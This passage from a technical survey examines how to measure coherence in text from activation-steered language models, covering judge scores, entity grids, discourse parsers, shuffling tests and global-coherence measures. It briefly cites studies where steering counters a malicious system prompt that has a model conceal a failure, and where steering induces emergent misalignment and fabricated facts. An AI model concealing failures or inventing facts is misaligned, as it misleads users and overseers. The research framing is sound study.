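If the 90% rule applies to linguistic quality, the minimum score is 85.5 and the best permitted strength is 3, which stays the same if the minimum is lowered to 80 or 75. If the rule applies to relevance, the best permitted strength is 1. From the same answers, a paper that scored linguistic quality would therefore report a strong and safe steering method, while a paper that scored relevance would report a weak one.

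The choice of judge can also affect whether a method scores above or below a fixed limit. Jin and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary steering vector in 17 test settings, using three additional judges: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Their method scored higher on coherence with all three, by 12.9, 11.7 and 16.1 points respectively, so the ranking of the two methods is fairly reliable. But the gaps from Gemini and GPT differ by 4.4 points, so the mean scores from these two judges must differ by at least 2.2 points for at least one of the methods.

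A minimum mean score also permits some very bad answers. If 80 answers score 95 and 20 score 25, the mean is 81, which passes a minimum of 80 even though a fifth of the answers are broken. Scores can vary widely in practice. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports a mean coherence of 70.7 with a standard deviation of 21.4 for vectors extracted from dialogues.

### Comparing methods over a range of coherence

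A single operating point can favour a method that happens to do well there. Izawa and colleagues therefore compare methods at every coherence level from 80 upwards. For each level c, they take the highest trait score that a method reaches with coherence of at least c, then average these trait scores over all levels up to the highest that every method can reach. (When the aim is to suppress a trait, a better score means less of it.)

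They used this measure to test their idea that steering the residual stream damages coherence by amplifying unrelated information. They calculated how much each attention head contributes to the persona direction in its layer's attention output. In each model, the same three heads, in layer 14 of the Llama model and layer 20 of the Qwen model, had high contributions for all six personas. In Qwen, switching off the high-contribution heads in the persona-related layers sharply reduced the trait while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable.

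Steering only the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. Each condition amplifies or suppresses one persona. Amplifying humour in Qwen gave an average trait score of 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the usual intervention on the residual stream after the MLP. The exceptions in Llama came from amplifying the safety-related personas. For hallucinating, intervening on the residual stream just after attention scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the three heads.

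The results suggest that where the model is steered affects coherence, but they don't prove that unrelated information causes the damage. Steering three heads also changes fewer of the model's activations, and that alone might reduce the damage.

### Three scores in one

Yang and colleagues combine their scores for concept (C), relevance (I) and fluency (F) into one "Overall" score, using the harmonic mean:

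O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. Later tests of each method use the steering strength that maximises its average overall score across all answers.

Suppose one answer has full marks for concept and fluency but is only loosely related to the instruction, so its scores are (2, 1, 2). Another stays on topic but has noticeable grammatical errors, so its scores are (2, 2, 1). Both get

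O = 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.5

so a partly lost topic and bad grammar look the same. An answer with scores of (1, 2, 2), which is excellent but mentions the concept only faintly, also gets 1.5. A rule that maximises O would be indifferent between three strengths that produced these three kinds of answer, although only the first two contain any damage.

Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, a perfect unsteered answer that never mentions the concept gets 0, and so does a loop that repeats the concept endlessly. A low overall score is therefore not evidence of incoherence. The harmonic mean does prevent a strong presence of the concept from making up for a completely irrelevant answer. Yang and colleagues calculate it for each answer before averaging, so a method also scores 0 if it puts the concept in half its answers and addresses the instruction only in the other half.

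The separate scores are much more informative. The table shows changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-2B, at the steering strength with the best overall score, for English instructions and 50 concepts.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with a tailored instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Learned steering at all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
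| Learned steering at one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Difference of means at one layer | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The two learned methods come from Heyman and Vandeputte. Their all-layer method reduces relevance seven times as much as fluency, so measuring only fluency would make it look almost harmless. The difference-of-means vector reduces both by about the same amount. Some loss of relevance is hard to avoid in this test, because the model has to work a concept into answers where it may not belong, but prompting the model to include the concept lowers relevance much less.

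A steering strength chosen for one kind of prompt may also do too much damage to coherence on another. Yang and colleagues kept the strengths fixed and switched to instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the difference-of-means vector, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58, while the gain in concept stayed at 0.31.

Across SteerScope, Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nineteen steer activations, two use prompts and two change the model's weights by training. The researchers plotted concept scores against the average loss on eleven measures of side effects, including relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests.

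Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt also caused more side effects. On the 9-billion-parameter model, for example, the all-layer learned method raised the concept score by 1.30 points but lost an average of 12 percentage points of each measure's range. It beat prompting on the concept and overall scores, so it would have ranked first on those scores alone.

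The result doesn't depend much on how the eleven measures are weighted. The researchers drew a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no other method beat the tailored prompt on both counts. When the weights favoured only a few measures, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. But none of the eleven measures is a coherence score, so the study gives better evidence about side effects in general than about whether steered answers are coherent.

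### Why researchers still use a single score

Judge models make large comparisons practical. For most of its steering methods, SteerScope covers 14 strengths, 500 concepts and 10 instructions per concept, or 70,000 answers per method and model. A person reading one answer a minute would need almost 1,200 hours to get through the answers for one method on one model.

A single rubric also works for any trait and question, without a reference answer. Izawa and colleagues could therefore score evil and humorous text on the same scale and plot coherence against steering strength for both. Perplexity is just as easy to compute, but repetitive text can score well on it, while a judge with a suitable rubric can penalise repetition.

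Large differences in these scores are unlikely to come from details of the rubric. Auto Steer's drop from 4.6 to 2.2 on a 5-point scale would count as damage under almost any reasonable definition of coherence. Herbster and colleagues also had their judge pick the better answer from each of several pairs, and the resulting ranking of steering strengths agreed with the scores. That check used the same judge, so it rules out a problem with the numerical scale but not a bias in the judge.

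Overall scores are less useful once a steering method is good enough to avoid collapse. An answer with a score of 70 may contradict itself, change the subject halfway through or lack a link between two sentences. To fix the method, a researcher has to know which of these problems occurred, and the score doesn't show that.

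## Measuring how one sentence follows another

When an answer becomes incoherent, the break often falls between two particular sentences. Linguists describe such breaks in several ways. Entity-based methods track the people and things a text mentions from one sentence to the next, while relation-based methods classify the links between statements, such as cause or contrast. Both can show where an answer stopped making sense, but researchers developed and tested them mostly on human writing, and some of their assumptions don't hold for steered text.

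### What each sentence is about

Centering theory explains why some texts are harder to follow than others with the same content. *Centering* (Grosz, Joshi and Weinstein, 1995) compares two versions of a story about John, who goes to a music store to buy a piano. In one, the next three sentences all begin with "He". In the other, two of them begin with the store, so the reader has to keep deciding whether the story is about John or the store.

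According to the theory, each sentence has a set of forward-looking centers, which are the things the next sentence could be about. Grosz and colleagues rank them mainly by grammatical role, with the subject first, then objects, then everything else. A sentence's backward-looking center ties it to the previous sentence. It is the highest-ranked of the previous sentence's forward-looking centers that the current sentence mentions again.

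The move from one sentence to the next can then be of three kinds:

- **Continue:** the backward-looking center stays the same and is also the highest-ranked thing in the new sentence.
- **Retain:** it stays the same, but something else now ranks higher, which often prepares a change of subject.
- **Shift:** it changes.

The theory predicts that runs of "continue" are easiest to follow and runs of "shift" hardest. Under its pronoun rule, a sentence that uses a pronoun for anything from the previous sentence should also use one for the backward-looking center. Grosz and colleagues illustrate a violation with a text about a man called John who has been acting oddly and phones Mike. If the next sentence is "John wanted to meet him urgently", the reader starts to look for a second John.

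Here is a constructed answer to the question about the bicycle chain:

> A bicycle chain rusts when water reaches it. It needs oil to keep the water off. The oil wears away in the rain. The chain therefore needs fresh oil after every wet ride.

The second sentence repeats the chain and the water. The chain ranks higher, so it is the backward-looking center. It is also the subject, and there is no earlier backward-looking center to compare it with, so this counts as "continue". The third sentence repeats only the oil, which makes it a "shift". The oil still links the fourth sentence to the third, but the fourth's subject is the chain, so it is a "retain".

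A good answer can therefore contain all three kinds of transition, and a single shift does not indicate damage. When Grosz and colleagues published the theory, no psychological experiments had confirmed the order of preference. Researchers have disagreed about what counts as an utterance and how to rank the centers, so two versions of the theory can make different predictions about the same text.

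### The entity grid

Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, kept the idea behind centering but let a program learn which patterns matter. Their method, the entity grid, is still part of the university course that Li and colleagues describe. It works as follows:

1. The program makes a row for each sentence.
2. It finds the people and things in the text and makes a column for each. Mentions that refer to the same thing, such as "the chain" and a later "it", share a column.
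3. It marks each cell S if the thing is a subject in that sentence, O if it is an object, X if it has another role, and – if it is absent. If a thing occurs twice in a sentence, the higher role counts.
4. It reads down each column and lists every pair of neighbouring cells, called a transition. For example, [S –] means that a thing was the subject of one sentence and absent from the next.
5. It counts each type of transition and divides by the total number of transitions.

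The coherent answer gives this grid:

| Sentence | chain | water | oil | rain | ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | S | – | – | – |
| 2 | S | O | O | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | S | X | – |
| 4 | S | – | O | – | X |

Each of the five columns has three transitions, for a total of 15. Four are [– –], so that type has a probability of 4/15, or 0.27. [S O] and [– X] occur twice each (0.13), and seven other types occur once each (0.07). The other six of the 16 possible types have a probability of zero. These 16 probabilities form the text's vector.

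The next answer starts the same way but then changes the subject, as if someone had steered the model towards weddings:

> A bicycle chain rusts when water reaches it. It needs oil to keep the water off. The bride wore a silk dress. She danced with the guests.

| Sentence | chain | water | oil | bride | dress | guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | S | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | S | O | O | – | – | – |
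| 3 | – | – | – | S | O | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | S | – | X |

No column has a mark in both the second and third rows, so the grid shows that the break is between the second and third sentences. The averages show it less clearly. A thing appears in both sentences in 4 of 15 transitions (0.27) in the coherent answer and 3 of 18 (0.17) in this one.

Counting centering transitions would even favour the wedding answer over the coherent one, because it has two "continues" and the coherent answer has only one. This is despite the wedding answer having one boundary with no backward-looking center. A simpler rule, that every sentence must mention something from the sentence before, favours the coherent answer, which passes at all three boundaries while the wedding answer passes at two. According to Barzilay and Lapata, a ranking based only on this rule competed well with more elaborate ones at ordering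 short descriptions of museum objects. The rule would still be wrong about some good texts, such as the strike story in the first section, in which two well-connected neighbouring sentences share no person or thing.

### Perfect continuity in a worthless text

The output of the small model that Macocco and colleagues steered towards "carrot" passes all of these tests. Suppose it repeats "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" four times. "You" is a subject in every sentence, and "carrot", which follows "are", is neither subject nor object:

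| Sentence | you | carrot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | X |
| 2 | S | X |
| 3 | S | X |
| 4 | S | X |

The grid has no gaps. Half of the transitions are [S S] and the other half are [X X], and every centering transition is a "continue". This text is the best of the three by any measure that treats more continuity as better.

Barzilay and Lapata's program does not simply add up continuity. It learns a weight for each type of transition from pairs of texts in which one is known to be more coherent, and then calculates

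score = Σ w_t · p_t

where p_t is the probability of transition type t and w_t is its weight. This doesn't solve the problem. Since the probabilities add up to one, the score is a weighted average of the weights, and no text can score higher than one that contains only the type with the highest weight. If that type is [S S], the ideal text has the same subject in every sentence and mentions nothing else. A weighted sum cannot express that some continuity is good and too much is bad.

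The same weakness affects measures based on similar words. Barzilay and Lapata compared the grid with a measure that uses latent semantic analysis (LSA) to represent sentences as vectors, based on which words tend to occur together, and then averages the similarity of neighbouring sentences. The LSA measure picked the more coherent of two summaries 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. They say this is partly because poor machine-written summaries often repeat themselves, so high similarity doesn't distinguish them from good ones.

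The missing factor may be whether a repeated mention adds information, which the mentions in the carrot loop never do. In their work on centering theory, Grosz and colleagues observe that using a full description instead of a pronoun works best when the description adds something, as when a writer first mentions "my dog" and later calls it "the mangy old beast".

Entity continuity therefore needs to be paired with a measure of new information. A simple one is the share of nouns, verbs and adjectives in each sentence that have not occurred before, averaged over all sentences after the first.

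| | Coherent answer | Wedding answer | Carrot loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring sentences with a thing in common | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Transitions with the thing in both sentences | 0.27 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| New content words per sentence | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The coherent answer scores between the other two on both of the last measures because it returns to some of the same things and adds new information about them. The repetitive bicycle text in the first section, which rephrases the same advice three times, scores only 0.10 for new words. Repetitive text that used synonyms would score higher, because this measure compares words and not meanings. The measure also has no ideal value for every text, so steered answers have to be compared with the unsteered one.

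### Links between statements

A text can keep mentioning the same things without making sense, as the self-contradictory bicycle text does. Discourse relations describe how one statement relates to another. Two large collections of annotated newspaper text have shaped how researchers label these relations.

In Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), a relation usually links a nucleus, the more central statement, to a satellite that supports it. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the satellite "His car is parked outside" is evidence for the nucleus "Kevin must be here". Some relations, such as a list, connect several nuclei of equal rank. The RST Discourse Treebank covers 385 documents and uses 78 relations. *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023) counts 53 with a single nucleus and 25 with several. RST also joins the relations into one tree for the whole text, which matters mainly for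 global coherence.

The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) bases its annotation on connectives such as "because" and "as a result". Annotators mark the two stretches of text that a connective links and label its meaning. Where neighbouring sentences have no connective, they choose one that would fit and label its meaning. They don't combine these relations into a tree. The collection contains about 18,000 relations with a connective and 16,000 without. The labels belong to four families: time; cause and condition; comparison; and expansion, which includes examples and restatements.

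In the coherent bicycle answer, "therefore" marks the last link as a result. A reader could insert "so" before the second sentence and "but" before the third. In the wedding answer, no connective fits between the sentences about the oil and the bride. The carrot loop is again a problem, because each copy contains a proper "if … then" condition and PDTB has a label for equivalent statements. A program that only counted how many sentences relate to their neighbours could give the loop a perfect score, so restatements need a separate count.

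Discourse parsers are programs that find these relations. An RST parser first cuts the text into units that are roughly clauses, then processes them from left to right. At each step it either adds the next unit or joins the two most recent pieces and labels the relation between them, until a single tree remains. A PDTB parser looks for connectives, finds the two stretches of text each one links, and labels the relation. It must distinguish "once" as a connective, as in "once it enters the lungs", from other uses, as in "once used to make cigarette filters". For neighbouring sentences without a connective, parsers commonly use a language model to turn the pair into a vector and a trained classifier to choose the label.

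### Combining things and relations

Liu and Strube tested whether this information improves automatic coherence ratings. Their program linked two sentences if they shared a noun, if one referred back to something mentioned in the other, or if a PDTB parser found a relation between them. They passed the sentences and links to a transformer in which each link could interact only with the sentences it connected. The model classified texts as low, medium or high in coherence or, for essays by language learners, in essay score. The table shows the percentage it classified correctly when RoBERTa, a small language model, encoded the sentences.

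| Information given to the model | Emails, forum posts and reviews | Stories written by GPT-3 | Learners' essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 60.1 | 60.6 | 75.1 |
| Text and shared things | 61.8 | 63.1 | 77.4 |
| Text and discourse relations | 62.5 | 63.7 | 77.7 |
| All three | 63.2 | 66.2 | 78.7 |

Relations between sentences helped slightly more than the things sentences share, and using both was best every time, with a gain of 3 to 6 percentage points over text alone. With Llama-3.1-8B as the encoder, using both raised accuracy on the GPT-3 stories from 63.1% to 69.1%.

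These numbers are too low for grading single answers. More than half of the GPT-3 stories got the top rating from human raters, so a program that always answered "high" would be right more than half the time. When Liu and Strube described the links in a prompt to an untrained Llama, its accuracy on the stories rose from 50.1% to 53.8%, which may be no better than always answering "high". Averages over hundreds of answers could still show a difference between steered and unsteered text, provided the errors affect both equally.

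Two further results are more encouraging for steered text, which is often of low quality and unlike the training examples. With both kinds of links, the model identified 81.2% of the low-scoring essays in one set of learners' essays, up from 66.7%. When Liu and Strube trained the model on Enron emails and tested it on the other emails, posts and reviews, the links raised accuracy from 47.5% to 53.8%.

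Liu and Strube used only PDTB relations. *Towards Modelling Coherence in Spoken Discourse* (2021) cites earlier work in which RST relations were more useful for judging written text, and *Neural RST-based Evaluation of Discourse Coherence* (2020) describes a classifier that processes the RST tree from the bottom up. A joint model with RST trees might therefore gain more.

### The sentence-shuffling test

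Human coherence ratings are expensive, so for years researchers mostly tested coherence models on artificially damaged text. They took a well-written text, put its sentences in random order, and checked whether the model scored the original higher. Random guessing is right half the time. A few hundred texts can produce thousands of test examples.

Barzilay and Lapata trained and tested the entity grid on news reports about earthquakes and official reports about aviation accidents, with up to 20 shuffled versions of each text. The grid scored the original higher than the shuffled version in 87.2% of the earthquake pairs and 90.4% of the accident pairs, compared with 81.0% and 87.3% for latent semantic analysis (LSA). Liu and Strube cite a transformer from 2021 that reached 97.9% on a shuffling test.

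The grid's good results depended on favourable conditions. When the researchers trained it on texts about earthquakes and tested it on texts about accidents, accuracy fell to 67.0%. The reverse gave 69.7%. They also identified which mentions referred to the same thing before shuffling the sentences, because the software that does this performs almost at random on shuffled text. This step can't be done for a steered answer, which has no undamaged original.

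The main objection is that shuffled text is unlike the incoherent text people encounter. Barzilay and Lapata conceded that it only partly resembles the faults of machine-written text. *How coherent are neural models of coherence?* (Pishdad, Fancellu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether models that are good at detecting shuffled text are also good at detecting other kinds of damage. One test joined the first half of one text to the second half of another on a different topic. In another, the model had to choose between the right and wrong endings of a short story. The table gives the accuracy of three neural networks on five-sentence stories.

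| Damage | ParSeq | CohLSTM | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled sentences | 77.8 | 89.6 | 94.8 |
| Half of the text replaced by another topic | 92.0 | 67.9 | 94.6 |
| Ending taken from another story | 81.4 | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| Wrong ending written by a person | 50.5 | 50.0 | 73.9 |

CohLSTM scored 12 points higher than ParSeq on shuffled sentences but 24 points lower on changes of topic, the kind of damage most like that in the wedding answer. A researcher who chose between them by their shuffling scores would therefore pick the one that is worse at detecting changes of topic.

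Pishdad and colleagues had no wrong story endings written by people to train on, so they trained the models on endings taken at random from other stories. CohLSTM learned to recognise these endings 93% of the time but did no better than chance on plausible wrong endings written by people. It had probably learned to detect a change of vocabulary rather than a break in the story.

Some researchers responded by making the artificial damage subtler, for example by shuffling only within a window of three sentences, or by removing one sentence and asking the model where it belongs. Pishdad and colleagues also replaced connectives and single words. Even these tests can contain shortcuts. In Pishdad and colleagues' test, over 85% of the replacements for "and" were "but", "or" or "as", so a model could do well by learning which substitutes are common.

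Others use texts that people have rated, such as the emails and reviews in Liu and Strube's experiments. Barzilay and Lapata did this early on with summaries written by people and by five automatic systems. They collected ratings from 177 volunteers, whose scores agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.77 between each rater and the average of the rest). The best version of the grid picked the more coherent summary in 83.8% of 80 test pairs. This is better evidence that grids can work on machine-written text. However, they also added extra human summaries and assumed that these were fully coherent, so the grid may partly have learned to recognise human writing rather than coherence.

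### Comparing steered and unsteered answers

No published study appears to have applied entity grids or discourse parsers to steered text. The experiment would not be difficult to set up. A researcher could use pairs of steered and unsteered answers like those of Adarsh and colleagues. A program would then build a grid and label the relations for both answers, and the researcher would compare four measures within each pair:

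- the share of neighbouring sentences that have a thing in common
- the share that have a discourse relation other than restatement
- the share of new content words
- the position of the first boundary with neither a shared thing nor a relation

The last of these would show whether steering breaks the text at once or only after a few good sentences.

The comparison has to allow for length, because longer answers have emptier grids even if they are equally coherent. In a text of four sentences, something mentioned only in the second sentence is absent from both sentences in one of the three transitions. In a text of 20 sentences, it is absent from both in 17 of 19. Herbster and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B wrote several hundred tokens on average when a system prompt asked it to be compassionate, and far fewer when it was steered toward compassion. Their limit of 50 tokens per answer would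 often leave only two or three sentences for the grid, so a fixed number of sentences, perhaps eight or ten, would be better.

Grids also reflect style. Barzilay and Lapata used them to distinguish articles in the *Encyclopedia Britannica* from versions for children, and accuracy rose from 78.6% to 88.8% when they added grid information to standard measures of reading difficulty. The difficult articles mentioned about twice as many things. If steering makes a model write more simply, the grids of its text will change even if the text stays coherent. The control from the first section, which uses a prompt to elicit the same trait, would show how much of the change comes from the trait.

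The most serious difficulty is that the parsers learned from edited newspaper text. Broken answers can mislead them in several ways:

- **References:** Software that decides what "it" or "she" refers to relies on the order of the text. On the summaries, the grid did slightly better without such software (83.8% against 80.0%), although this was a difference of only three pairs.
- **Forced structure:** An RST parser of the kind described above joins all units into one tree, so it will produce a tree even for the wedding answer.
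- **Misplaced connectives:** If a steered model writes "therefore" between unrelated sentences, a parser may label the link as a result because of the word alone.
- **Text without sentences:** *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports strongly steered answers from Qwen3.5-27B that consist of repeated markers or almost nothing. An answer with only one sentence has no transitions, so the measures are undefined. Leaving such answers out would make strong steering look better than it is.

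Comparing steered and unsteered answers in pairs cancels out parser errors only if the errors are equally common in both. Suppose 80% of neighbouring sentences are properly linked in both kinds of answer, but the parser misses 10% of the links in the unsteered text and 30% in the steered text. The measured rates would then be 72% and 56%, a gap of 16 points even though the true rates are equal. A researcher would therefore have to label a sample of each kind of answer by hand and measure the parser's error rate on each.

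## Measuring whether the whole text holds together

An answer can drift far from its question without an obvious break between any two sentences. Measures that compare neighbouring sentences, such as the entity grid, will then detect few problems. Other measures compare each part of a text with the question or with an undamaged answer, or check whether the parts come in a sensible order. All of these measures need a careful baseline on long texts, because unsteered text also gets worse as it gets longer.

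### Similarity to the question

Here is a constructed answer to the question "How do I stop my bicycle chain from rusting?"

> Oil will stop the chain from rusting. Oil also stops tools from rusting. Rust spoils garden tools. Garden tools are good presents. Wrap good presents in paper. Wrapping paper comes from trees.

A simple way to compare two sentences is to count the nouns, verbs and adjectives they share, treating "rust" and "rusting" as the same word. The question has four words of these types ("stop", "bicycle", "chain" and "rust"), and each sentence of the answer also has four. The cosine similarity of any two sentences is therefore the number of these words they share divided by four.

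| Sentence | Similarity to the previous sentence | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Every sentence shares at least half its words with the one before, but the last three share none with the question. This decline shows only if each sentence is compared with the question separately. Macocco and colleagues compared whole texts with their prompts, which can show that a text goes off topic but not where.

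Word overlap can also rank a good answer below a drifting one. One good answer is "Wipe the chain dry after every ride. Put oil on each link. Store the bicycle in a dry shed." Its neighbouring sentences share no words, and its average similarity to the question is 0.17, compared with 0.25 for the answer that ends with trees. A sentence encoder should do better, because it can represent oil and links as related to bicycle chains. But any measure of similarity to the question gives its highest score to a text that just repeats the question, so a researcher has to compare steered answers with unsteered ones at the same position in the text.

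### Similarity to an undamaged answer

Similarity to the question is not a useful measure when the question leaves the topic open. For a task that asked for any sentence, Klerings and colleagues compared steered sentences with unsteered ones. This similarity was lower than on their other tasks. They compared only outputs with the requested tense or aspect, so the topic changed even when steering worked as intended.

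A low score means that the text changed, not necessarily that it got worse. In one example, steering towards the past tense changed an ocean sunset to one over an open plain, while steering towards the present tense replaced the sunset with one of the 25-year-olds mentioned earlier. The present-tense version has much less in common with the original but is still readable.

In a small set of examples, the amount of drift depended on when steering was applied. The model had to repeat "It is snowing" while being steered towards the past. Steering only at the token before the verb gave "It was snowing", which keeps the meaning. Steering the final tokens during generation gave "It was a day". A vector that is harmless when applied at one token can therefore change the topic if it continues to be applied.

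Herbster and colleagues used longer answers and compared them with those of the unsteered model under the good system prompt. For honesty, they matched individual sentences. Precision P is the average similarity between each steered sentence and the closest baseline sentence, and recall R is the same in the other direction. The final score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a steered answer repeats one good sentence five times, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.40. Its F1 is 0.56, because most of the baseline answer has no counterpart in the steered one. But F1 doesn't depend on sentence order. If the steered answer were the baseline answer with its sentences shuffled, F1 would be 1, because each sentence would still have an exact match.

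For compassion, they compared the vectors of whole answers. On Llama-3.3-70B, both kinds of similarity were highest at about the layers where the judge model gave the best trait scores. This is good evidence that the answers had the intended content, but little evidence of how well they were organised.

### Separate scores for the whole and for neighbouring sentences

Zhu and colleagues trained CoUDA, a fairly small network with 233 million parameters, to distinguish coherent passages from damaged ones. It scores a text of n sentences in two ways, using the same network f:

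S(global) = f(whole text)

S(local) = average of f(sentence i, sentence i + 1) over the n − 1 neighbouring pairs

The overall score is a weighted average, (1 − λ)·S(global) + λ·S(local), with λ set to 0.5.

CoUDA's training passages came from CNN and Wikipedia and had two to five sentences. The researchers shuffled the sentences in 5,000 passages. In about 10,900 others, they used a second model to replace one sentence. This model was given only the text before the gap or only the text after it, so that its sentence would fit one side better than the other. In a passage about three cities bidding for the 2018 Winter Olympics, it wrote that the Olympic committee would meet to pick the host. That follows from the sentence before, but the next sentence goes back to the committee receiving applications. When the model was given both sides, its sentences often fitted too well to serve as examples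 of damage, and CoUDA's correlation with human ratings was more than 0.2 lower.

CoUDA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human coherence ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Training on shuffled passages alone gave 0.58, and training on replaced sentences alone gave 0.63. The global score matched the ratings better than the local score, and combining the two scores matched them best.

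For steered text, the global and local coherence scores are more useful when reported separately, because a text with 0.9 for global and 0.3 for local coherence gets the same overall score as one with the values reversed. The local score is also an average, so it can stay high despite a single bad break in the text.

Gradual drift differs from both kinds of damage in CoUDA's training data. A shuffled passage stays on one topic, and a replaced sentence disrupts the passage at only one point. It is therefore unclear whether CoUDA would give the answer about wrapping paper a low global score. CoUDA's scores also correlated less well with human ratings on texts longer than five sentences, probably because none of its training passages were that long.

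CoUDA does not receive the prompt either, so it can't detect a coherent answer to the wrong question. Zhu and colleagues defend this choice with a test of another evaluation model, UniEval. Giving UniEval the source article as well as the summary raised its correlation with the ratings only from 0.587 to 0.592. But even a badly organised summary is usually about its article, so the article provided little extra information. The prompt should matter much more for steered answers, which may not address the question at all.

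### The order of functions in a text

Many kinds of text follow a typical order. Recipes usually deal with the ingredients before the cooking, and news reports open with the main event. Liu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Structure Measuring*, turn this regularity into a measure called Positional Discourse Divergence (PDD). A classifier labels the function of each sentence. The program then cuts the text into N consecutive parts, or bins, and compares the mix of functions in each bin with the mix in a reference text:

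PDD = (1/N) · Σ KL(pₙ + ε ‖ qₙ + ε)

Here pₙ is the distribution of functions in bin n of the reference, qₙ is the distribution in the generated text, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A PDD of zero means the two texts have the same mix of functions in every bin.

For example, suppose a reference recipe has eight sentences. The first half has three about preparation and one about cooking, and the second half has one about preparation and three about cooking. A generated recipe swaps the two halves. With one bin, both texts are half preparation and half cooking, so PDD is 0. With two bins (and ignoring ε), each bin contributes 0.75·log 3 + 0.25·log(1/3), and PDD is 0.55. With as many bins as sentences, even swapping two neighbouring steps could count as a difference. The number of bins sets how much local variation the measure allows.

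To test PDD, the researchers took human-written texts and made two damaged versions of each, one with all the sentences shuffled and one with sentences shuffled only within sections. People then chose the more coherent version. The table shows how closely the measures matched their choices, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Measure | News | Long answers to questions | Recipes |
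|---|---|---|---|
| Same function at each exact position | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| PDD | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

PDD did no better than BERTScore on news and only slightly better on the other two genres, with just 50 pairs of texts in each. Liu and colleagues point out that BERTScore had an advantage because both versions contained the same sentences as the reference. Articles on different events may share a structure but very little content, and only a measure of structure could detect that similarity. This argument is plausible, but the comparison with human choices did not test it. The comparison also used shuffled text, which is unlike most steered text.

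A researcher could apply PDD to steered answers by comparing a set of them with a large set of unsteered answers. Comparing sets is better than comparing single answers because the answers to questions in the study had about six sentences and the researchers used three bins, which leaves about two sentences per bin, too few to estimate a distribution. The classifier needs training examples labelled by people for each genre, and it may mislabel damaged sentences. PDD also ignores subject matter. An answer about bread dough could get a perfect score whatever the question was, as long as its functions came in the usual order, so a researcher would also have to measure similarity to the question.

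### Summaries, where the source fixes the content

It is easier to specify what a summary should contain than what a free answer should contain. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian steered thirteen models as they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. The steering vectors targeted topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability. GPT-5-mini graded 250 of the summaries at each steering strength on scales from 0 to 1, and BERTScore measured their similarity to reference summaries.

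| Steering strength | Faithful to the source | Coherence, grammar and fluency | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The researchers read the summaries and describe two stages of damage. The model first invents facts that suit the steering direction, then at higher strengths repeats words associated with it. The scores in the table don't show this order, since language quality falls before faithfulness does. The scored summaries were probably steered for readability, because their simplicity also changed with steering strength. The researchers found that invented facts were more common when steering for sentiment.

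One example shows both invention and contradiction. After the Malaysian airliner MH17 crashed in Ukraine, people criticised Finnair on social media for claims about its flights there. When steered towards positive sentiment, Llama-3.2-1B generated a summary in which Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The summary also contains claims that the airline did not fly over Ukraine, that it apologised for its flight there, and that it has both continued and decided not to fly there. Each statement is readable, but they can't all be true. The unsteered summary is also a little muddled about this, so steering a model this small made an existing weakness worse.

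Similarity to a reference summary can fall for reasons other than damage. The reference summaries are neutral in tone, and prompting the model for a positive or negative summary also lowered similarity slightly. Undamaged summaries reach only 0.60, since there are many good ways to summarise an article.

### Repetition over a conversation

Damage that is barely noticeable in one answer can build up over several. Herbster and colleagues had two copies of a model talk to each other. One had the malicious system prompt and the steering meant to counteract it, and the other played the user. In 20 honesty scenarios, the user asked about a different part of a concealed failure in each of five turns. In 40 compassion conversations, a distressed user sought support over ten turns.

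They tracked two kinds of repetition. Sentence reuse is the share of sentences in a reply whose cosine similarity to a sentence from an earlier turn is above 0.8. Four-word reuse is the share of distinct four-word sequences in a reply that had already occurred in an earlier turn. On both measures, replies repeated the most with the fixed vector, less when activations were moved to a fixed target, and the least with the reflection method. Coherence scores stayed stable with all three methods in the honesty scenarios. In the compassion conversations, they declined over the ten turns only with the fixed vector.

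Both measures also rise without steering, because each new reply has more earlier text to match. Suppose each earlier reply has a 3% chance of containing a given four-word sequence. The chance of a match is then 3% in the second turn, when there is one earlier reply. By the tenth turn there are nine, and the chance is 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24%, even though the writing is no more repetitive. Herbster and colleagues therefore report the unsteered conversations alongside the steered ones. Some reuse is reasonable, since a person comforting a friend for an hour will repeat a few phrases.

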